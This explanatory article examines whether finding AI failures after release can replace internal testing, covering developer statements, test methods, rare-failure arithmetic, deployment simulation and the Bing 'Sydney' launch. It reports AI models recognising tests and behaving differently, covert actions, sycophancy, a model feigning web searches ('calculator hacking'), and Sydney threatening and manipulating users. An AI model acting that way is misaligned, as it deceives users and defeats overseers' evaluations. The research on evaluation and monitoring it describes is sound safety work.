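# Discovery of AI model failures after release as a substitute for internal testing

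## What is the claim that release can do the work of internal testing?

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before they release it. Testing continues after release on a far larger scale and in a less orderly way. Users put the model to purposes that its developer never tried, journalists and researchers probe it for weaknesses, and some of them report what they find. Developers, their former employees and outside critics disagree about how much safety work can be left to this later checking. At one end of the dispute is the view that release is itself the best test, because the public will find the flaws that matter and the developer will repair them within days. On this view, a company that holds a model back for more testing loses time and gains little safety.

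Two terms help to state the view exactly. Internal rigor is the testing, review and willingness to delay that a developer applies before anyone outside can use a model. Outside discovery is the finding of a model's failures by users, journalists, independent researchers or third parties whom the failures affect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Internal tests cannot anticipate every way in which a model will fail.
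2. Users and researchers will expose the failures that the tests miss.
3. The developer will correct those failures quickly.
4. The harm that the failures do in the meantime is tolerable.

Therefore a developer does not need strict internal standards.

Developers freely admit that internal testing has limits, so that part of the claim is the easiest to establish. The other parts need more support. Outsiders expose a failure only if they encounter it, recognise it as a failure and tell someone who can act. A developer can correct a model quickly only while it controls the copies in use. Whether the harm done before a correction is tolerable depends on what the model can do, because working help with a cyberattack can do far more damage than an insulting answer.

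Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow. The premises concern failures that internal tests would have missed, but the conclusion supports relaxing tests that do catch failures. A company that drops a useful test releases the failures that test would have found, along with the ones nobody could have foreseen. A defender therefore has to add that outsiders would also catch the failures the test would have found, and that the harm to users in the meantime would be less than the burden of testing and delay.

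The argument responds to a much stricter demand. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, asked what a project needs before it can responsibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. He wrote the essay in 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In a summary from that year, quoted beneath the essay, MIRI defined an operationally adequate project as one with strong security, the ability to keep its research closed, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy priority on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It thought such a project would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial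 time on safety, and it expected most approaches to AGI to take years to align after the fact. Someone who trusts release to find the faults can reply that nobody could complete such preparation in advance and that nobody needs to, because use will supply the missing knowledge.

### Complement and substitute

Many arguments for learning from release support a weaker conclusion than the one above. They support the complement claim, that outside discovery adds to internal rigor, which remains necessary. The substitute claim is that outside discovery and fast correction make strict internal rigor unnecessary. Both claims start from the premise that tests miss things, so a company that repeats this premise has not said which claim it holds. Its launch decisions are better evidence. When its own testers have serious doubts, a developer that believes the complement claim will delay the launch,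 while one that believes the substitute claim will launch and find out from users whether the doubts were justified.

OpenAI has defended learning from release under the name "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases models in successive steps and uses what each release reveals to make the next one safer. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and concludes that deployment taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

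OpenAI had prepared for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Earlier campaigns had relied on people writing long articles by hand, so the company capped the length of the model's outputs. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. Meanwhile, it stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some produced spam for dubious medical products and others role-played racist fantasies. Neither use had featured much in its first risk assessments.

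OpenAI still did not recommend release in place of testing, so its position is the complement claim. Its list of methods began with risk analysis before deployment, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It opened GPT-3 to a small private group first and ran pilots of new uses with a few customers, to learn at small scale before any larger launch. It also used what it learned from users in its internal work. It built classifiers, programs that sort text by type, to detect content that broke its rules, and then used them to clean the training data of later models. OpenAI admitted that it had thought of GPT-3 as a research artifact and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. A footnote added that some models will benefit more than others from study before deployment.

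In February 2023, a week after opening a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that it had to build the product in the open because "this can't be done solely in the lab". The surrounding text is mostly about improving a new kind of product through feedback on what people found valuable and how they wanted it to behave. Microsoft also wrote of learning from the real world "while we maintain safety and trust". If these words are taken literally, Microsoft claimed that public use is necessary but did not claim that it is enough.

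OpenAI wrote something similar in 2023, in a passage it later quoted in a comment to a US government agency. It said it worked hard to prevent foreseeable risks before deployment, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

OpenAI was bolder in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. It wrote that, if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and that it learns from iterative deployment rather than just from theoretical principles. But it also called for "pre- and post-deployment assessments", evaluations throughout training, and several layers of defence, so that an accident would require all of them to fail. OpenAI also allowed that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the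 model had helped to develop. Both OpenAI, with "alone" in 2022 and "just" in 2025, and Microsoft, with "solely", qualified their claims in ways that leave room for work inside the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the claim in the strongest terms of any developer. An opinion article in The Hill quoted him telling a conference for software developers that "gradual iterative deployment is the best way to address the safety issues". This ranks release above every other method, but leaves open how much testing must come first. The article criticized Altman for not explaining how repeated releases would address safety issues. OpenAI's 2022 account does describe a mechanism, in which observed misuse leads to better detection and cleaner training data, though it works on failures that have already happened to somebody.

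Critics of the 2025 statement disagreed about how much of it to accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it in part "to figure out when to stop". He also thought that OpenAI's reasons were primarily commercial, and that safety happened to be a reason for the same policy for the time being. If he is right about the motive, a company could keep releasing models after the safety argument no longer holds, because its commercial reasons would remain.

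*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author essay published by MIRI, argued that a company that does not know whether its system could cause human extinction should not release it until it knows, and that the company carries the burden of proof. This objection challenges the assumption that harm from failures after release will be tolerable. It has little force when a developer can fix the failure, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a great deal when a system's first serious failure would leave nobody able to fix it.

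### A claim that practice implies

It is hard to find anyone openly arguing that release can replace internal testing. OpenAI and Microsoft do not say in these statements that strict internal testing is unnecessary. The argument that developers believe this anyway is based on their behaviour, and most of it comes from people who have left OpenAI.

Part of the dispute is over what iterative deployment originally meant. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It gave a few news outlets a demonstration version, then released a partial model, and released the full one months later (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's 2025 statement described this as caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company and the first-listed author of its 2022 lessons, disagreed. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI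 Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, he argued that the staged release was itself iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each stage, and that the caution had been responsible. On his account, iterative deployment includes holding a model back. A company that comes to see such restraint as an early mistake can still use the term while moving towards releasing models first and fixing them later.

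In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles the most severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported in a separate article that Steven Adler, who also co-wrote the 2022 lessons, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that have received further training. Dropping the requirement leaves more to the judgment of whoever is preparing a launch, though it does not prove that the tests stopped.

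David Robinson, who had helped draft the framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, made the most direct accusation in October 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *'Time for trial and error is over'*. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and Tom's Hardware, in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, quoted him as saying that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The following month California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of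 safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Robinson's account carries weight because he saw the launch process from the inside, but it is one man's judgment of a culture. California's charge is an allegation in a lawsuit. Neither shows that OpenAI's leaders think testing is unnecessary. They could sincerely believe that release complements internal testing and still run a schedule that leaves too little time to act on that belief.

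OpenAI's written position has meanwhile moved towards more rigorous internal checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This places a check well before release. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described containing models during research, and testing their alignment while only its own staff use them.

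### How a developer tests and corrects a model

OpenAI described its ordinary release routine in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. Other companies may follow different steps.

In an offline evaluation, a developer runs a model on a fixed set of test prompts before release and scores its answers. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the prompts stay the same, the developer can compare a new version directly with the old one. The scores don't measure how the model behaves in situations that no prompt covers. In 2022 OpenAI also complained that the available academic sets often used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those real users type.

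In expert testing, experienced staff talk to the model in long sessions and judge whether its answers seem right. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Its testers know the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and they can notice changes in the model's manner that aren't captured in any score. Because the testers report impressions, their findings are harder to weigh against good scores on other tests.

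In red teaming, testers inside and outside the company try to break a model's safeguards to see whether it withstands known attacks and to uncover new risks. OpenAI uses red teaming for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and for products that introduce new kinds of risk, so a routine update to an existing model can be released without red teaming.

Safety evaluations check whether a model meets a minimum standard, and a failure can block the launch. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how models answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, and whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to block a launch.

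The last step is an A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It starts these tests only after its safety checks, but they involve real users, so an A/B test is already a small release.

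When a fault appears after launch, the fastest remedy is usually to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. This can change behaviour within hours and requires no retraining. Rolling back to the earlier version is more thorough, provided that version was acceptable. OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o took about 24 hours. Slower repairs include changing the training, adding guardrails and writing new evaluations for the next version to pass. OpenAI promised all three in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer can also limit how much people use the model or cut off those who abuse it.

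These remedies depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Mowshowitz therefore distinguished closed iterative deployment from the open kind, in which a company lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. He thought a developer could responsibly be far more aggressive with closed releases, because it has better options if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make them use it.

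## Why can public use reveal failures that internal tests miss?

The case for learning from release depends mostly on scale. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer can therefore test a model carefully, find no failures, and still release a product that fails somewhere every hour. This supports the first premise of the argument for release, that internal tests cannot anticipate every failure, and part of the second, that users will expose what the tests miss.

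### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and that each conversation is an independent trial. A single conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n conversations in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, a failure occurs once in a million conversations. If the developer runs 10,000 test conversations, the failure has about a 1% chance of appearing. The developer would need roughly three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it before release. If the public holds 500 million conversations a week with the model, the failure will occur about 500 times in the first week.

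A model can also pass an internal test without a single failure and still fail many times in public use. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 0.05. For small p, this chance is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so pn must be about 3. Ten thousand conversations without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At 500 million conversations a week, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 150,000 failures a week.

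In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once per million. Such a model averages one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, although they approximate it as 1.

They also measured how much a test can miss by taking one answer to each prompt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small models whose weights are public. When they took one answer per request, always using the model's most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. The figure for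 the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Large commercial models may refuse more reliably, which would lower p but also make the remaining failures harder to find by testing.

The formula applies to tests that resemble ordinary use. Red teamers instead look for prompts on which the model is especially likely to fail. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300, so a small team can find flaws that random sampling would miss. But the team learns little about how often ordinary users will run into those flaws, and it finds only the kinds of failure it thought to look for.

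### What users do that testers do not

Users phrase requests in ways that testers didn't try, and small changes in wording can greatly change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For a paraphrase that asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. A developer that tested only the first wording would have thought the model almost perfectly safe on this subject.

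People also use models for purposes the developer never considered, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. They talk to a model for hours, which can expose faults that build up over a long exchange, and many tests miss these because they score a single reply. They write in languages, dialects and mixtures of the two for which the developer may have few test prompts and no staff able to judge the answers. Some also try much harder to break the model than a paid tester with a deadline can, and they adapt each attempt to the model's previous response.

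A developer can narrow each of these gaps by hiring more testers, translating its prompts or running longer sessions, but it cannot anticipate every use that millions of people will think of.

### Models that recognise a test

Running more tests helps only if a model fails as often in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, puts this in doubt because the model may then behave differently. If it behaves better in tests, the rule of three bounds only the failure rate in tests, not the rate in use, however many tests the developer runs.

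In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, working with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, improved on the method in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a genuine need. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to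 0.95 on transcripts in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

Both studies used direct questions, so they measured what a model can recognise when prompted to look. Li and colleagues left open whether a model would think of the question unprompted.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI show how obvious ordinary tests can be to a model. They had GPT-5.2 judge, in a fresh session, whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from users trying out the model or doing school assignments.

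The same study examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. Without being prompted, the model stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But rates differ widely between tests and models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

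*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on how much this recognition changes behaviour as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of open-weight models and found only a limited effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts something that matters to the user or developer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a new training method cut such actions from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model, but warned that growing awareness of tests might account for some of the drop.

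Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models also suggest that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found no egregious misalignment in the later Claude Opus 4.6 during preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its results weak evidence.

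Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test, because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It is safest to treat a good score on a recognisable test as weaker evidence than the same score on an unrecognisable one, though nobody can yet say how much weaker. Real conversations largely avoid this problem, which gives public use an advantage that doesn't depend on scale. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* concluded that governments should strengthen safeguards after deployment and standardise access for independent evaluators.

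### How far better internal methods close the gap

Developers can try to predict rare failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did so using small samples. For each prompt in a test set, they estimated the probability that it would produce a given harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few most dangerous prompts. The researchers found that, after a transformation, the highest probabilities rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extended it to estimate the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

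They tried this on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse settings in which they forecast the worst case, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer that expects between 50 and 5,000 failures a week knows much more than one whose tests found none.

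Jones and colleagues' forecasts are based on the assumption that test prompts and public prompts come from the same source. They did not study what happens when adversaries adapt or users find new purposes, and they checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Their method addresses the scale of public use but not unforeseen uses.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed in a different way. They changed a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from this altered model and weighted each harmful one by how probable it was under the original model compared with the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of containing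 such a failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has and most outsiders lack. The researchers tested it on small models that answered single questions without extended reasoning.

These techniques start from a behaviour that somebody has already thought to measure. To find unexpected behaviour, testers need realistic situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment. A more direct approach is to reuse what real people have written.

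Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method that they call deployment simulation:

1. They drew random messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information, and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. They had the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. They used automated graders to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count known kinds.
4. After release they made the same counts on real traffic and compared them with the forecast.

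The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half from one release to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

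Replay did less well when compared with the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. They were more useful where the rate actually changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning. The researchers also improved the method after GPT-5.4's release. They finalised the new forecasts before looking at the results, but a developer deciding whether to launch would not have had those forecasts.

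The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attributed most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, and concluded that an audit would have revealed it before release, although this is only one success and the fault was fairly common.

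Replay is hardest when a model acts on the world. If an unreleased model sends real network requests or edits live files, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the matching version of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

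A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million old ones. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with an ability that the old model lacked. Williams and colleagues warned against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes in ability.

Replay also depends on an earlier release, because a developer has recent conversations to replay only if the public was already using its product. The researchers tried replacing these with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which was better than chance but weaker evidence than the private data gave. Replay is therefore a good example of public use complementing internal testing, because past conversations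 improve the next internal test and keep some failures from reaching users.

### Lessons from software and medicine

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same statistical problem decades ago. Life-critical systems have traditionally been required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than three centuries.

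Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the alternatives: statistical models of how software improves as engineers remove its faults, models based on the reliability of its parts, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each had limits, and they judged that even a combination of them could not establish such extreme reliability for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

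This strongly supports the premise that tests miss failures, but not the conclusion that a developer may test less. If nobody can show that a flight control program is safe enough, it is sensible to rely on it less or add independent protections, since the goal is to prevent crashes rather than learn from them. Most chatbot failures do far less harm than a crash, so a developer can tolerate a higher rate of them.

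Drug regulators require companies to run clinical trials before a new medicine is approved and to keep monitoring and reporting side effects after it goes on sale, because trials can miss some of them. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the reaction may still affect up to one patient in a thousand. Patients in ordinary care may also be older or sicker than the trial volunteers, or take other medicines at the same time, much as users bring unexpected purposes to a chatbot.

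The comparison with drugs is too favourable to AI developers in one respect. A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a model can recognise a test and behave differently, and its developer can change its behaviour from one day to the next after release.

### From a failure to a report

If a model completed 500 million conversations without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below six in a billion, a far lower bound than laboratory tests could establish. But a developer learns of failures only through complaints, news stories and its own monitoring, so a week without reports may mean only that failures went unnoticed.

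The number of reports equals the number of failures times the share that users recognise times the share of those that they report. The failure in the earlier example occurs 500 times a week. If users recognise one case in ten and report one in a hundred of those, the developer will receive one report every two weeks. Its staff must then find that report among all the others and notice that it describes something new.

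Professional auditors miss failures in the same way. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. If they had been sure to notice a single case, finding none would have ruled out rates above about 4 in a million. But they assumed that their procedure would reliably detect a new kind only once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds, so they could rule out only rates above about 29 in a million.

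A failure's visibility matters as much as its frequency. When a chatbot insults someone, that person knows at once and can publish a screenshot. Calculator hacking occurred in roughly one GPT-5.4 reply in 2,800, so many people must have received an affected answer. OpenAI's graders could identify it because they had the model's full reasoning, which the company does not show to users. Users saw an answer that appeared to come from a search, and they had no reason to complain if the sum was right.

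## Had Microsoft been warned about Sydney before the launch of Bing Chat?

Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened people, many of whom published the results, and Microsoft restricted it within ten days of its launch. If outside discovery works for any failure, it should work for one this easy to see. But a user in India had described the same kind of behaviour on Microsoft's support forum eleven weeks before the launch.

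### From the forum post to the cap

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature it was testing in India. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta wrote that the chatbot became rude after he compared it to a robot named Sofia. When he warned that he might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to or believe him. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, "I am beyond your feedback."

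Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resembled those that became famous in February. Gupta had also provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening it as he grew frustrated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. But Futurism found reports from other users of the same chatbot throughout the thread.

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened the new Bing as a limited preview and began admitting people from a waiting list. According to Fortune (2023), they included hackers seeking the chatbot's secrets and people looking for film showtimes. Both groups soon had strange conversations with it, and Willison (2023) collected several of them in *Bing*.

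On 12 February, a user asked where the latest *Avatar* film was playing. The chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and the film was not yet out, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and demanded an apology. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had extracted the chatbot's system prompt, asked what it thought of him. It called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important than not harming him. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, published a conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and claimed he was unhappily married.

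About a week after the launch, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that most users would not encounter the problem because producing it took a lot of prompting.

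The high approval rating is compatible with a serious fault, because a fault that only 1% of users encounter can lower the share of satisfied users by at most one percentage point. Two years later, user ratings also did not reveal a different fault at OpenAI.

On 17 February, Microsoft announced in another post in its series *The new Bing & Edge* that it was capping use at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats, and on 21 February it raised the caps to 6 and 60.

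### Whether testers could have found it

Microsoft defended itself in its announcement of 21 February, *The new Bing and Edge*, writing that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and that it was running an open preview to find such unusual uses. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had already told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", according to Mollman.

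Microsoft's post describes what its own testing usually finds, while Scott's remark is about what any testing could find. A failure that testers missed is a reason to release a model only if better testing would have missed it too; otherwise, it is a reason to improve the tests.

Long conversations are easy to test, because a tester needs no special knowledge or large group of users and only has to continue past the fifteenth question. When Microsoft introduced the cap, it disclosed that about 1% of public chats had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a random sample of 300 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one that long. People in an early preview may chat for longer than most, and a long conversation may not turn hostile. But testers could have held long conversations deliberately instead of relying on chance.

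The chatbot sometimes went wrong in fewer than 15 questions. In the excerpts that Willison quoted from the *Avatar* conversation, it accused the user of wasting its time after about eight messages. Von Hagen appears to have got his reply after a single message. These examples weaken Microsoft's explanation that only long sessions went wrong, and they make the failure look easier to find in testing.

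Microsoft tested the chatbot before launch. Its *The new Bing* (2023), which the company updated that April, describes red teaming of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, from late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to provoke harmful responses from the model with no additional safeguards in place. A team of experts then attacked the Bing product in many rounds before the preview, and other testers looked for faults without trying to break it. But the account dates the discovery of what it calls "conversational drift" to the preview period.

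The account also describes a method well suited to finding such drift. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might produce harmful content, and a second chatbot used them to play a user talking to Bing. A simulated user can continue for 50 turns almost as easily as for 5. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that the team had refined until the labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft does not say when it built the simulator, which may have been after the launch, but nothing in the design depended on public use.

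A hostile chatbot might have passed Microsoft's tests because of what they measured. The measures Microsoft lists covered jailbreaks, harmful content and "ungrounded" content, meaning statements that the search results don't support. A declaration of love or a demand for an apology might not have counted as any of these. To catch such behavior, testers would have had to think of measuring the chatbot's manner over a long exchange.

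Microsoft had reason to expect problems because of Tay, a Twitter chatbot it released in 2016 and withdrew in less than 24 hours after the bot produced racist and sexist messages. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, thought that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. Tay had shown that ordinary users could provoke a chatbot into misbehaving, although Sydney's declarations of love were a different kind of failure that Tay's case did not predict.

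### How the complaint got lost

The customer service representative who answered Gupta's thread wrote that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Her question suggests that nobody had told the forum's staff about the trial. Another user in the thread wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely".

On 19 February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the November thread. As Matsakis reported, Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

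Users had complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's own forum, but Parakhin thought there had been no complaints and took that as evidence that it had behaved well. The earlier formula for the number of reports therefore needs another factor, the share that reach someone who can act, because complaints make no difference if none of them do.

The trial in India was an early release, and outside discovery worked as its defenders expect. Ordinary users encountered the failure, recognised it and described it in detail. But iterative deployment also requires the developer to use what a release reveals, and there is no sign that anyone used this thread before the launch. By contrast, the February conversations reached Microsoft's leaders through social media and the front page of *The New York Times*. Publicity can make up for a poor reporting channel, but failures that make good stories are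 more likely to receive it.

Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when *Fortune* asked about it, Mollman reported. Answering general questions about Sydney, the company said the name was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The distinction is fair, since a complaint about one model does not prove that its successor will behave the same way. But Microsoft also claimed that insights from the Indian tests had helped inform the new Bing. If lessons from the older models carried over, complaints about them deserved attention too.

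It is also unclear how old Gupta's model was. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopedia article, Microsoft began testing a version of the Indian chatbot with an early form of GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, which is too vague to show whether the testing began before or after his post. If he was talking to that version, he was complaining about a model closely related to the one Microsoft launched in February. If he was talking to an older one, the same hostility appeared in successive models, which suggests that it was not specific to one version.

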